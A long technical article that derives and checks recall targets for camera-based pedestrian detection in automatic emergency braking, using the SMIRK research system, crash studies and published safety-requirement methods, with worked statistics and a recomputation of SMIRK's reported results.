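Euro NCAP is a consumer programme that awards cars up to five stars. Manufacturers can legally sell a car with a poor rating, but few want to. Its tests cover more kinds of encounter than Regulation 152 does: adults crossing from either side, a child emerging from behind parked cars, people walking along the road, and pedestrians crossing a side road into which the car is turning. Some tests take place in the dark.

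For 2026, Euro NCAP reorganised its rating into four parts: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Pedestrian braking belongs to crash avoidance. The new protocol also adds variations around the standard scenarios, to discourage manufacturers from tuning a system to one set-up. Testing these variations is closer to what a detector requirement needs, because a network can perform very well on a familiar mannequin in a familiar position and worse when either changes slightly.

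A car loses points for a failed run, but it can earn some credit for slowing down even if it does not stop. The total helps a buyer compare two models, but a developer cannot convert it into a recall figure, because two cars with the same score may have lost points for different reasons. One may fail to detect pedestrians at night, while the other detects every pedestrian but brakes too gently.

### What a pass proves

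If a car's true success rate in a test is p, the probability that it passes ten independent runs in a row is p¹⁰. At a success rate of 74 percent, that probability is about 5 percent, so ten consecutive passes give 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at least 74 percent. For n consecutive passes, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/n), which is 86 percent for 20 runs and 94 percent for 50. A lower bound of 99 percent requires 299 consecutive passes.

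Testers tend to run ten different combinations of speed, light and mannequin, and rarely repeat one set-up ten times. The 74 percent then applies to the average success rate over the ten combinations, and the rate for any single combination may be much lower. If each combination is run once, a car that always stops in nine of them but stops only once in twenty attempts in the tenth still has a 5 percent chance of stopping in all ten tests. If the tenth is the dark test on low beam, the average hides poor performance in the condition where pedestrians most need the system.

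Even a very large number of passes would show only how a vehicle performs under track conditions, where the mannequins wear specified clothing and move at specified speeds on a clean, dry surface. NHTSA describes the tests as idealised and acknowledges that it cannot efficiently test all the variability of real roads. A detector requirement is worth having alongside the track tests because a developer's own test data can cover many more people, backgrounds and kinds of weather.

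### How many crashes the systems prevent

Researchers estimate the effect on real roads by comparing the crash records of cars with and without pedestrian braking. A 2022 IIHS study, which NHTSA cites, found that cars with the system had 25 to 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes. Those two figures are alternative estimates and not a confidence interval, so the uncertainty is wider than the range suggests. IIHS found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

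A more recent estimate is much lower. In 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which NHTSA and car makers pool data, reported that the systems reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by about 9 percent. PARTS linked manufacturers' records of each car's equipment to police crash reports, so researchers were less likely to misclassify a car. But its category includes cyclists, whom many of the older systems were not designed to detect, so the two estimates cover somewhat different crashes. Both studies are observational, and people who choose cars with more safety equipment may also drive differently.

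A detector that finds 99 percent of pedestrians can still reduce crashes by only 9 or 27 percent, because the two kinds of percentage have different denominators. Recall covers every pedestrian in the test data, most of whom are easy to see and would never have been hit. The crash studies count collisions that happened even though a driver was also watching the road, and these are disproportionately the dark, sudden or fast encounters.

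An example with partly invented numbers shows how the loss occurs. According to NHTSA, the front of a light vehicle strikes 67 percent of injured pedestrians, so of 1,000 crashes in which cars without the system injure a pedestrian, about 670 are of a kind the system could address. If 60 percent of these happen in light and at speeds the developer designed the system for, 402 remain. If the pedestrian is visible early enough for the car to stop in 70 percent of those, 281 remain. With an encounter recall of 99 percent, the system would prevent 279 crashes, a reduction of 28 percent.

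If encounter recall were 90 percent, the system would prevent 253 crashes, a reduction of 25 percent. Raising recall to 99 percent would add only about 3 percentage points to that reduction, a difference easily lost in the uncertainty of a field study. The measured crash reduction, whether low or high, is therefore weak evidence about whether a detector achieves 99 percent recall.

Crash counts also miss part of the benefit. If the system slows a car from 50 to 15 km/h before it hits someone, the police may still record a pedestrian crash, although the injuries are likely to be far less severe. A detector that finds the pedestrian slightly too late for the car to stop can still save a life, even though the car would fail the no-contact test.

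## Deriving the recall target

None of these tests specifies a recall figure, so the developer has to work one out from the harm that the system should prevent. The developer starts with a hazard, establishes how much time the car has to avoid it, and decides what share of encounters the system must catch. Only then can the developer decide in what share of images the detector must find the pedestrian. SMIRK's developers analysed the hazards themselves but shortened the process by taking most of their numbers from earlier work.

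### Two hazards

The organisations behind SMIRK held a workshop to identify what could go wrong. Borg and colleagues report two hazards:

| Hazard | Severity | Controllability |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Very high, with a high risk of death | High, because the driver can brake |
| Ghost braking | High, and possibly fatal | Very low, because the driver has no chance to counteract the braking |

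SMIRK's top-level safety requirement is that the system must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues turned the "if" into a requirement to identify pedestrians in every valid scenario once time to collision falls below 4 seconds, and the "only if" into a requirement to reject input that doesn't resemble the training data. Because a detector can also mistake something familiar for a person, they added a limit on false positives.

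The workshop rated both hazards in words and did not set an acceptable rate for either. Its results show that the developer has to limit both errors, but they don't provide the numbers needed to calculate a recall figure.

### Where SMIRK's numbers came from

Borg and colleagues set six performance requirements for the part of SMIRK that recognises pedestrians. They apply to people on or close to the road once TTC is below 4 seconds. Two of them draw on a 2019 paper by Henriksson and colleagues, and most of the others draw on AMLAS or the pedestrian-crossing study by Gauerhof and colleagues.

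| Requirement | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93 percent | An example in AMLAS |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7 percent | Henriksson and colleagues |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1 percent | Henriksson and colleagues |
| Runs of five consecutive images with at most one miss, within 80 m | At least 99 percent | Gauerhof and colleagues, who gave no percentage |
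| Error in the pedestrian's position, within 80 m | At most 50 cm | Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images a second | Judgement that a faster reaction would hardly shorten the stopping distance |

The 93 percent figure began as an illustration in a methods guide. Borg and colleagues say they validated it empirically, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. Such tests can show that SMIRK reaches 93 percent, or that it stops for simulated pedestrians at that recall, but not that missing 7 percent is acceptable, because that depends on how often people step in front of cars and what happens when the system fails to react.

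A developer also can't replace 93 percent with 99 percent in this requirement. Borg and colleagues calculate the percentage over all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only 96.3 percent on their verification data.

The only 99 percent figure in the list applies to runs of five images. Gauerhof and colleagues required that the detector miss an object in no more than one frame out of five. They allowed one miss because the car's computer has limited power and may not identify every object in every frame, and because the component that receives the detections ignores changes that last a single frame, so an isolated miss does no harm.

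SMIRK differs on both points. The camera in the crossing study takes 30 images a second, so five frames last a sixth of a second, and at 60 km/h the car travels about half a metre for each missed frame. SMIRK takes 10 images a second, so five frames last half a second, and at 70 km/h the car travels nearly 2 metres for each missed frame. SMIRK also has no component that smooths over a missing frame, but it hardly needs one, because it brakes on the first detection that passes its safety cage. A miss before that point only delays braking. The one-in-five rule may be sensible for SMIRK, but the reasons for it were based on a different car.

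Borg and colleagues give the requirement in two places, but only one uses 99 percent. In their results, they check whether at most 3 percent of the runs fail, which is a 97 percent requirement. With the safety cage active, the verification result falls between 97 and 99 percent, so it meets only the lower requirement.

### How many images the detector gets

SMIRK's 4-second threshold comes from an earlier braking system whose architecture the project followed. Borg and colleagues confirmed that the threshold suited SMIRK by calculating braking distances at different speeds. The similar calculation below assumes braking at 8 metres per second squared and a stationary pedestrian in the lane.

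At 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres a second, a TTC of 4 seconds corresponds to 78 metres. The car needs 19.4² / (2 × 8) = 24 metres to stop, so it can travel 54 metres, or about 2.8 seconds, before it has to brake. The detector gets about 27 images in that time. In general, for a speed v and a deceleration a, the time available before braking is 4 − v/(2a) seconds.

A wet road shortens this time. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 38 metres to stop, which leaves the detector 2.1 seconds, or about 20 images. Brakes also need time to build up pressure, and if this takes 0.3 seconds, the 27 images on a dry road become 24 or 25. Doubling the image rate would let the car react at most a twentieth of a second sooner, or about 1 metre at this speed, which supports the judgement that 10 images a second is enough.

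Twenty-seven images is close to the best case at this speed, because the pedestrian is in plain view throughout. In the US test where a child steps out from behind parked cars, the detector may get only three or four. A recall target that is more than high enough for the first case can be too low for the second, so a developer needs to know which case the target has to cover.

### From images to encounters

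Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian in a share r of images, and that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. A run of five images then meets the one-in-five rule with probability

r⁵ + 5r⁴(1 − r),

where the first term is the chance of no misses and the second the chance of exactly one. At a frame recall of 99 percent, 99.9 percent of runs pass. At 93 percent, only 95.8 percent pass. A detector that just meets SMIRK's first requirement would thus normally fail its fourth. To get 99 percent of runs to pass, the developer would need a frame recall of about 96.7 percent.

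If the misses instead come in long stretches, so that the detector finds the pedestrian in either all five images or none, the share of runs that pass equals the frame recall. The developer needs 99 percent frame recall for 99 percent of runs to pass. This is one way to derive the 99 percent target from an existing SMIRK rule.

SMIRK's results are much closer to this second case. Within 80 metres, the detector without its safety cage missed 210 of the 152,186 pedestrians in the verification images. If those misses had been independent, about 3 of the 152,395 runs of five images would have contained two or more. Borg and colleagues counted 201, so the misses clearly came in clusters. An attacker's printed jacket would be designed to cause such clusters.

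The one-in-five rule is nonetheless a poor guide to danger, because it can rank a detector that causes a collision above one that only delays braking slightly. Suppose two detectors each miss 28 images in a long test. The first misses 14 pedestrians for two images each, which delays braking by at most 0.2 seconds. The second misses a single pedestrian for 28 images in a row, so the car doesn't brake in time and hits them. Each pair of misses causes four of the overlapping runs to fail, so the first detector fails 56 runs, while the second fails only 30.

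A developer who wants encounter recall therefore has to model how long misses last. Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) did this in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* for a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle with the help of YOLOv3, an older relative of SMIRK's detector. In their model, the chance of a detection rises as the car gets closer and depends on whether the detector found the obstacle in the last few images. They include this dependence because weather and the car's position change little from one image to the next.

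A much simpler model already shows how strongly the answer depends on this. Assume that frame recall is 99 percent at every distance, and vary only the chance that one miss follows another. The table gives the chance that the detector never finds the pedestrian while the car can still stop:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | With 27 images | With 3 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (independent) | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000,000 |
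| 50 percent | 1 in 6.7 billion | 1 in 400 |
| 90 percent | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 123 |
| 99 percent | 1 in 130 | 1 in 102 |

Frame recall is the same in every row. For long approaches, encounter recall ranges from almost 100 percent to slightly above 99 percent. For short approaches, it is close to 99 percent once misses tend to persist.

The same calculation gives the frame recall needed to reach a chosen encounter recall. If misses are independent, finding the pedestrian in 99 percent of encounters requires a frame recall of only 16 percent with 27 images per encounter, or 78 percent with three. If a miss lasts for the whole encounter, the required frame recall is 99 percent in both cases. Setting the frame target equal to the encounter target is therefore cautious for encounters of equal length, and reasonable until someone has measured how misses cluster.

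### From encounters to harm

The encounter target itself should follow from the harm that the developer is prepared to accept. In its simplest form:

harm rate = dangerous encounters per hour × (1 − encounter recall) × chance of harm given a miss

Solved for recall, this becomes:

encounter recall = 1 − acceptable harm rate / (dangerous encounters per hour × chance of harm given a miss)

The inputs in this example are invented and chosen to give a target of 99 percent. A car meets a pedestrian on a collision course once in 10,000 hours of driving. When the system misses the pedestrian, the driver also fails to react one time in ten, and half of the resulting collisions cause serious injury, so the chance of serious injury given a miss is 5 percent. The developer accepts one serious injury from missed pedestrians per 20 million hours of driving. The required recall is then 1 − 0.00000005 /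 (0.0001 × 0.05) = 99 percent.

| Change to one input | Required encounter recall |
|---|---|
| None | 99 percent |
| Dangerous encounters ten times as rare | 90 percent |
| Dangerous encounters ten times as frequent | 99.9 percent |
| Driver fails to react in half the cases | 99.8 percent |
| Acceptable harm rate ten times lower | 99.9 percent |

Few developers will know the first two inputs to within a factor of ten, so the equation can justify any target from 90 to 99.9 percent. Its main use is to make the assumptions explicit so that others can challenge them. A reviewer should also ask whether the developer chose the recall first and then found inputs to match, as in the example.

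The calculation should count the driver's ability to brake only once. SMIRK's high controllability rating assumes the driver can brake, which in the equation lowers the chance of harm given a miss. A developer who counts only encounters in which the driver has already failed to brake can't also apply this reduction. The two ways of counting encounters give very different frequencies, and combining the lower frequency with the reduced chance of harm makes the required recall too low.

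Missed detections also have different consequences in a driver-assistance system and a self-driving car. Without SMIRK, the example car would cause one serious injury every 200,000 hours. Any recall above zero would lower that rate, as long as drivers don't pay less attention because they trust the system. In an assistance system, 99 percent recall would remove 99 percent of the harm in encounters where the car could still stop. A self-driving car has no driver to fall back on, so it could miss a pedestrian whom an attentive human might have seen.

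### Splitting the risk by hazard

The simple equation treats all dangerous encounters alike. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, developed a method that splits them up and links the crash rate of a self-driving car to the errors of one perception component. For each hazard they define a "hazardous misperception pattern", which combines a driving scenario with the sequences of detection errors that would cause a crash in it. They then multiply three quantities:

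- how often the scenario occurs;
- how often such a sequence of errors occurs in the scenario;
- how often the sequence leads to a crash.

The total crash rate is the sum of the rates for each hazard, plus an allowance for unidentified hazards. A developer can calculate this total from measured errors, or start with an acceptable crash rate and divide it among the hazards.

In the worked case, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. Its lidar detector, PointPillars, runs at 10 frames a second, and an approach lasts up to 55 frames. In physics calculations and simulation, the worst interruption in braking became dangerous after 0.48 seconds, or 5 frames. The car also has a tracker, which keeps a record of detected objects and drops one only after nine missed frames in a row. The detector therefore has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames before a crash is possible.

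Salay and colleagues next measured how often the detector misses the car ahead in single frames. They took the frames from KITTI, a public collection of recordings from a small German city, and separated crowded scenes from the rest:

| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Observed miss rate | 5.2 percent | 4.5 percent |
| Upper bound on miss rate (99 percent confidence) | 6.7 percent | 11.0 percent |
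| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames, at the upper bound | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

Weighting these results by how common the two kinds of scene are gives a dangerous sequence in at most one approach out of 10,000. Crowded scenes account for almost nine tenths of that bound, although they make up only about 4 percent of the scenes and the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. Their share is so large because the test data included only 67 frames of crowded scenes, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. More test data from crowded streets would lower the bound without any change to the detector.

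Salay and colleagues' final bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for each tenth of a second of driving. They assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres, so a car travelling at 40 km/h makes 80 such approaches an hour. The bound is therefore equivalent to about one crash in 10,000 approaches, or one in about 125 hours. Using the observed miss rates instead of their upper bounds gives about one crash in 21,000 hours. Neither figure predicts real crashes, because several of the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, but the example shows how easily a reader can underestimate a risk stated over an unfamiliar unit of time.

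The binomial formula behind these results assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues accept this assumption for typical cars but not for unusual ones, where a detector that misses the car once will probably keep missing it. Pedestrians vary more in shape and clothing than cars do, so the problem is probably at least as serious for pedestrian detection.

Salay and colleagues count only the errors relevant to the hazard, in this case failures to detect the vehicle directly ahead, whereas ordinary recall gives equal weight to every labelled object. Counting errors this way would improve almost any recall requirement. For SMIRK, it would mean counting only pedestrians on a collision course for whom the car can still stop.

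To use the method in full, a developer needs the frequency of every dangerous scenario, a simulation accurate enough to find the dangerous sequences of errors, and test images from each combination of scenario and viewing condition. The test images are probably the hardest to get. Even in a well-known public data set, Salay and colleagues found only 67 suitable frames for crowded scenes.

### Starting from a safety objective

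Aviation regulators publish acceptable failure rates for different degrees of severity, which gives developers a number to start from. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, used such a rate to derive the required recall of a detector that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew when it finds one. Because the pilot remains the main safeguard, much like the driver in SMIRK's hazard analysis, the safety assessment rates a failed warning as minor. US guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours.

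A fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that can lead to the hazard, divides this allowance among the parts of the system. After adjustment for flight length and the number of signs along the way, the detection component may miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. In the terms used for SMIRK, that is an encounter recall of 99.98 percent.

The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least 6 of them, so it fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the chance of a miss in a single image and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is the sum of C(12, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ for k from 7 to 12, where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. This sum reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds this down to 0.1, which gives a required recall of at least 90 percent per image.

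A target of 99.98 percent per encounter thus becomes 90 percent per image. The result also depends on the confirmation rule. Pai finds that rules requiring five, six or seven detections out of twelve lead to recall requirements between about 82 and 91 percent. A stricter rule lets fewer false alarms through but requires a better detector.

The weak point is again the independence assumption, which Pai discusses openly. Successive images from a moving aircraft resemble one another, so the misses are not independent. Pai argues that the assumption is acceptable for writing the requirement but not for verifying it, and that the developer must test the finished component on realistic image sequences. This defence is fair only if the developer tests the 99.98 percent figure. If every miss lasted for all 12 images, a detector with 90 percent recall would overlook one sign in ten, 500 times the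 permitted rate, and testing only the per-image requirement would not reveal this.

The approach is still more traceable than SMIRK's, because each number follows from the one before. Pai makes the related criticism that earlier work on pedestrian detection, including that of Gauerhof and colleagues, explains the choice of measures and values but gives little detail on how the values follow from safety objectives.

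To copy the derivation, a car developer would first need an agreed failure rate, which SMIRK's hazard ratings don't provide. The developer would also need a lot of independent data. Pai calculates that confirming the detector's miss rate to within about one percentage point requires at least 26,393 independent images. A braking system's test set may contain more images than that in total, but far fewer independent ones.

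### The price of a higher target

The simplest way to raise a given detector's recall is to lower its confidence threshold, which also produces more false positives. A developer can set the threshold to reach a chosen recall or a chosen number of false positives, but that threshold then determines the other value. Meeting limits on both may require a better detector or a second check.

SMIRK's recall follows from the limit its developers set on false positives. They ran the trained detector on 27,843 images held out from training and chose the threshold, 0.448, at which false positives per image came to 0.1 percent. That is about 28 false boxes, so the choice rests on few errors. On new images the detector exceeded the limit, and the safety cage had to remove the excess, which also reduced recall.

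SMIRK's design explains much of why its limits allow 7 percent misses but only 0.1 percent false positives, a gap that may seem to favour the driver over the pedestrian. A single false box that passes the cage makes the car brake at full power, while a single missed image delays braking by a tenth of a second.

Even a false-detection rate of 0.1 percent may be too high. If false boxes appeared independently in one image out of 1,000, a car approaching a harmless object would have a 2.7 percent chance of producing at least one false box over 27 images. False detections that cluster in long stretches affect fewer drivers than the same number scattered, so assuming independence overstates ghost braking. Clustering has the opposite effect on misses, so the same assumption understates missed pedestrians.

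The average also doesn't show which images contain the false boxes. False boxes matter most for ghost braking in images without a pedestrian, because a badly placed box around a real pedestrian can still justify braking. Fewer than 4 percent of SMIRK's verification images within 80 metres lack a pedestrian, so a detector that made no errors elsewhere could draw a false box in one of every 37 pedestrian-free images and still meet the limit.

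The invented figures from the risk equation illustrate how much ghost braking a gain in recall would justify. Suppose that one ghost braking in 1,000 causes a serious injury, for instance when the car behind runs into the braking car. Compared with no system, a system with 99 percent recall would then prevent more injuries than it causes if ghost braking occurred less than once in about 200 hours. Raising recall from 99 to 99.5 percent prevents far fewer injuries, and one additional ghost braking in 40,000 hours would cancel the benefit. Real figures would differ, but each further step towards 100 percent prevents less harm than the one before and, if achieved by lowering the threshold, usually adds more false detections.

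Neither Gauerhof and colleagues nor Pai accounts for this downside when deriving requirements. Gauerhof and colleagues mention that the car should not stop unnecessarily but leave that requirement aside. They also treat anyone within a metre of the crossing as about to cross, which they admit may cause some needless stops. Pai considers only situations in which a sign is present, and acknowledges that this makes the resulting requirements too optimistic.

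Requiring agreement between several images can ease the conflict. In the model by Cleaveland and colleagues, the brakes respond only if the detector has found the obstacle in at least two of the last three images. If false boxes occur independently in one image out of 1,000, two occur within the same three images only about three times in a million. The developer could use that margin to lower the confidence threshold and catch more pedestrians. However, the rule delays braking by at least one image, which hardly matters when the detector has 27 images but takes up a good part of the time when it has three. The rule also doesn't prevent braking for a traffic cone that looks like a pedestrian in every image.

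## Verifying the target on ordinary inputs

Once a developer has set a target, testers must check whether the finished system meets it. They first run the detector on stored images, which are easy to obtain in large numbers, and then let it operate the brakes in a simulator or on a track. The inputs at this stage are ordinary, meaning nobody has altered a scene to cause a miss. SMIRK's developers published enough counts for outsiders to check the system against a target of 99 percent recall, although they did not set that target themselves. Within 80 metres, the detector reaches 99 percent alone but not when combined with the safety cage.

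### Preparing the test

Testers need images that were not used in training. Borg and colleagues put each of their eight simulated people in only one of three data sets. The development set, used for training and tuning, shows a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual. The developers checked their progress on an internal test set with two other adults. The verification set, which they held back until the model was ready, shows a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

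Verification recall therefore measures how well SMIRK detects people absent from its training images. A random split would have put nearly identical frames of the same person into both training and test data, so a detector that had only memorised those people would have scored well.

A separate team should run the test, because developers who can see the results are tempted to try several settings and keep the best. Engineers from Infotiv led SMIRK's verification and took no part in building the detector, which Semcon developed with support from RISE. The separation was less strict for the closed-loop tests, because two authors from RISE and one from Semcon decided that SMIRK had passed the tests of its two main requirements.

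Before opening the verification data, the testers should freeze everything that affects the score, including the trained network, its confidence threshold, the cage's threshold, the overlap a box needs to count as a hit, and the set of images in the denominator. They should also choose the slices, the parts of the data that get their own scores. SMIRK's testers had nine, including women, children and running pedestrians. Testers who choose slices after seeing the results can nearly always find one that scored badly by chance, or leave out one that exposed a real weakness without saying so.

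If developers correct a failure found on the verification images and retest on the same images, those images have become development data. Confirming the correction requires images of new people and new scenes.

### How many encounters a test needs

As with runs on a test track, showing at least 99 percent encounter recall with 95 percent confidence takes 299 independent encounters without a miss. The confidence level means that a system with a true recall of only 99 percent would pass such a test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a passing system has a 95 percent chance of meeting the target.

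Testers can also plan for some misses. If the true encounter recall is r, the chance of at most k misses in n encounters is the sum of C(n, i)(1 − r)ⁱrⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to k. The required n is the smallest number for which this chance is no more than 5 percent at r = 0.99:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if true recall is 99.5 percent | Chance of passing if true recall is 99.9 percent |
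|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22 percent | 74 percent |
| 1 | 473 | 32 percent | 92 percent |
| 2 | 628 | 39 percent | 97 percent |

A system that beats the target by half a percentage point will therefore fail all three tests more than half the time. To demonstrate 99 percent recall, a developer needs either a system with recall much closer to 99.9 percent or a far longer test.

Before they start, the testers have to decide how many misses to allow. Suppose they plan 299 encounters with no misses allowed, extend the test to 473 with one allowed if the system fails, and extend it again to 628 with two allowed if it still fails. A system with exactly 99 percent recall would then pass about 9 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

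Any slice with its own 99 percent target needs its own test encounters. Separate targets for men, women and children would require 897 encounters in total without a miss. A system with 99.9 percent recall in each group would pass all three tests only 41 percent of the time, so a developer should reserve separate targets for the slices that matter most.

### Why 208,884 images are a small sample

SMIRK's verification set has 208,884 images, of which 202,712 show a pedestrian. If misses were independent between images, the detector's recall within 80 metres would be known to within about 0.02 percentage points. But the images come from 1,848 recordings, 616 for each of the three people, with an average of 110 pedestrian images per recording, and misses tend to cluster within a recording.

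Statisticians correct for this with a design effect. If n images come in groups of m, they are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent images, where ρ is the correlation between misses in the same group. SMIRK's pedestrian images are equivalent to about 17,000 independent images if ρ = 0.1, about 3,700 if ρ = 0.5, and only 1,848, the number of recordings, if ρ = 1.

Even the recordings are not independent, since each person appears in 616 of them. The recordings vary in walking speed, direction and starting distance, which helps if those factors cause misses. If clothing causes misses, however, the sample size is only three outfits. Even if a system handled all three perfectly, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it can handle at least 37 percent of outfits.

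Some situations also count much more than others because they produce more images. The simulated car stands still in every recording while the pedestrian moves. At 10 images a second, a pedestrian who walks 90 metres along the road at 1 metre a second appears in up to 900 images, while one who runs across at 4 metres a second appears in roughly 36. People move along the road in only 9 percent of the recordings, but those recordings probably contribute close to 40 percent of the pedestrian images. Missing a runner therefore barely affects frame recall, even though runners leave the car the least time to brake.

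### SMIRK's recall, recomputed

SMIRK's recall follows directly from the true positives and false negatives that Borg and colleagues report for the verification set:

| Pedestrians | Images | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 m | 87,012 | 99.81 percent | 96.64 percent |
| Within 80 m | 152,186 | 99.86 percent | 98.05 percent |
| All distances | 202,712 | 97.90 percent | 96.54 percent |
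| Woman in business clothes, all distances | 67,569 | 99.89 percent | 99.87 percent |
| Construction worker, all distances | 67,609 | 99.92 percent | 96.15 percent |
| Child, all distances | 67,534 | 93.89 percent | 93.59 percent |
| Cut off by the edge of the image | 1,031 | 84.0 percent | 78.1 percent |

With the cage active, SMIRK found 149,214 of the 152,186 pedestrians within 80 metres, which is 98.05 percent. Borg and colleagues report the recall as 0.9905, which would meet a 99 percent target. That figure is almost certainly an error, because the F1 score in the same row, which combines precision and recall, is correct only if recall is 0.9805. In the row for 50 metres, they report a recall of 0.9805 and 2,972 misses, but elsewhere they give 2,927 misses, the only one of the two counts that agrees with the total number of pedestrians. Reviewers should always ask for the counts and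 recalculate the recall. RISE also provides a command that reruns the evaluation at any confidence threshold, so outsiders can check the evaluation as well as the arithmetic.

The cage removed 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres, and 307 false boxes within 80 metres, or nine correct detections for each false one. That ratio understates the loss, because about half of the detector's false boxes within 80 metres were badly placed boxes around children, for whom braking would have been right. The cage did reject every false detection of a pyramid, the shape that had fooled the detector.

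#### The construction worker

The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 lost detections (92 percent), the child for 203 and the woman in business clothes for 13. The worker's clothing is a likely reason, because the autoencoder in the cage was trained on three people in casual or office clothes and rejects whatever it can't reconstruct well.

Borg and colleagues don't break down the worker's results by distance, but recall at close range can be estimated from their other counts. Children make up 28,964 of the 87,012 pedestrian images within 50 metres. If the two adults share the rest equally, each appears in about 29,000, and the worker's recall in that range is about 91 percent. SMIRK's requirements allow a miss rate of at most 7 percent within 50 metres, which the system probably exceeds for the worker. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately only for children,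 whom they call the "most troublesome slice".

The internal test set did not reveal this problem. On its two adults, the cage removed only 20 correct detections within 80 metres, and recall with the cage was 99.81 percent. A developer who tested only on this set would have reported that the system comfortably met the 99 percent target. Across both test sets, the cage performed badly on one of five new people, which is consistent with it failing for anywhere from under 1 percent to over 70 percent of people outside the training data.

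The overall figure also depends on how many construction workers the test includes. In SMIRK's verification data, one pedestrian in three is a construction worker. If the share were one in 100, recall within 80 metres would be about 99.6 percent and the same system would meet the target, even though it would miss construction workers just as often. Road workers would then be among the people least protected by a system that had passed. Setting a separate target for each kind of pedestrian avoids this.

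A developer could add road workers to the autoencoder's training images, but only one of SMIRK's eight people is a road worker, so no unfamiliar worker would be left to test the change on.

#### People at the edge of the image

The "occluded" slice in Borg and colleagues' tests contains pedestrians whose boxes touch the edge of the image, as when somebody walks into view. SMIRK's ODD has no parked cars for a child to step out from behind, so the slice does not test that case.

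The image edge explains most of the detector's own errors at close range. The detector missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres and 165 at the edge of the image. These are probably the same images, since only someone near the car can reach the edge of the camera's view. The internal test set has a similar pattern, with 173 misses within 50 metres and 169 at the edge. The detector seems to find nearly everyone who is close and fully in view, but to have trouble with the first and last few frames of a crossing. The first frames matter more because they determine how soon the car can brake for someone who runs in from the side.

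### The requirement for runs of five images

SMIRK's written requirement is that 99 percent of runs of five consecutive images contain at most one miss, but the test's threshold is only 97 percent. The detector alone meets both thresholds. With the cage, 3,499 of 152,090 runs within 80 metres fail (2.3 percent), so the system passes the test but does not meet the written requirement.

Both figures appear in an earlier version of the paper by Borg and colleagues and in the published article, so the mismatch is not a late typing error. The project's detailed test protocols may show which figure the team intended. Unless they do, the 99 percent requirement is best treated as unmet for the complete system.

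The counts also allow a rough estimate of how long the misses last. A stretch of L consecutive misses, with L at least two, causes L + 2 overlapping runs to fail. If nearly all 2,972 misses within 80 metres came in such stretches, there were about 260 stretches, averaging 11 images or 1.1 seconds each. At 70 km/h the car covers 22 metres in that time.

In live operation the gaps could be longer, because once the cage rejects an object, the object stays rejected. The image counts probably don't reflect this rule. In some recordings the worker walks away from the car, so under the rule a rejection at 40 metres would have continued past 50 metres, yet the cage caused no misses beyond that distance. A recall of 98 percent on stored images may therefore mean a lower encounter recall, and only closed-loop tests can show how much lower.

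### Closed-loop tests

Borg and colleagues ran SMIRK in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. It braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In every run, the detector reported the pedestrian in the first image after the radar's warning. The slowest detection took 52 milliseconds, within the 100 milliseconds between images.

If the scenarios were a random sample of encounters, braking in all 25 would show with 95 percent confidence that SMIRK brakes in at least 88.7 percent of encounters. Avoiding the collision in 23 of 25 would show, with the same confidence, only that it does so in at least about 77 percent. SMIRK braked for the construction worker in all four runs that include him. This doesn't contradict the image results, because a system that detects him in 91 percent of images would detect him in the first image of all four runs about 69 percent of the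 time.

Borg and colleagues selected the scenarios systematically rather than at random. They divided six properties, such as the pedestrian's appearance, direction and speed, into a few values each, which gives 2,430 combinations. They then used pairwise testing, which selects a small set of scenarios in which every pair of values from different properties occurs together at least once. This method finds faults that depend on two conditions, such as the pedestrian being a child and being far away, with far fewer tests than running every combination.

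The 25 scenarios are too few for complete pairwise coverage, although Borg and colleagues describe it as complete. Six appearances and five directions form 30 pairs, and each scenario can cover only one. The pedestrian moves straight towards the car in only one scenario, and that run ended in a collision. The car started at less than 36 km/h in 14 runs and at more than 54 km/h in only four, although the ODD extends to 70 km/h. Four runs used the man in business clothes, who also appears in the training data.

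#### The two collisions

The two collisions are hard to explain. In one, the car was travelling at 16 metres a second and the pedestrian ran towards it from 20 metres away. Braking at 8 metres per second squared from the start would have reduced the impact speed to between 3 and 4 metres a second. The recorded impact speed was 15.99 metres a second, so the brakes had almost no effect.

In the other, the car was travelling at 11 metres a second and the pedestrian started 15 metres away. Hard braking would have stopped the car in about 8 metres, but it hit the pedestrian at 3.1 metres a second.

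Either the simulated brakes acted slowly or the radar warned late. Borg and colleagues measure the detector's delay from the moment the radar first reports a time to collision below 4 seconds, so a result of zero shows that the camera and cage added no delay, but not that the whole system reacted promptly. Testers should also measure the delay from the moment the pedestrian first became visible.

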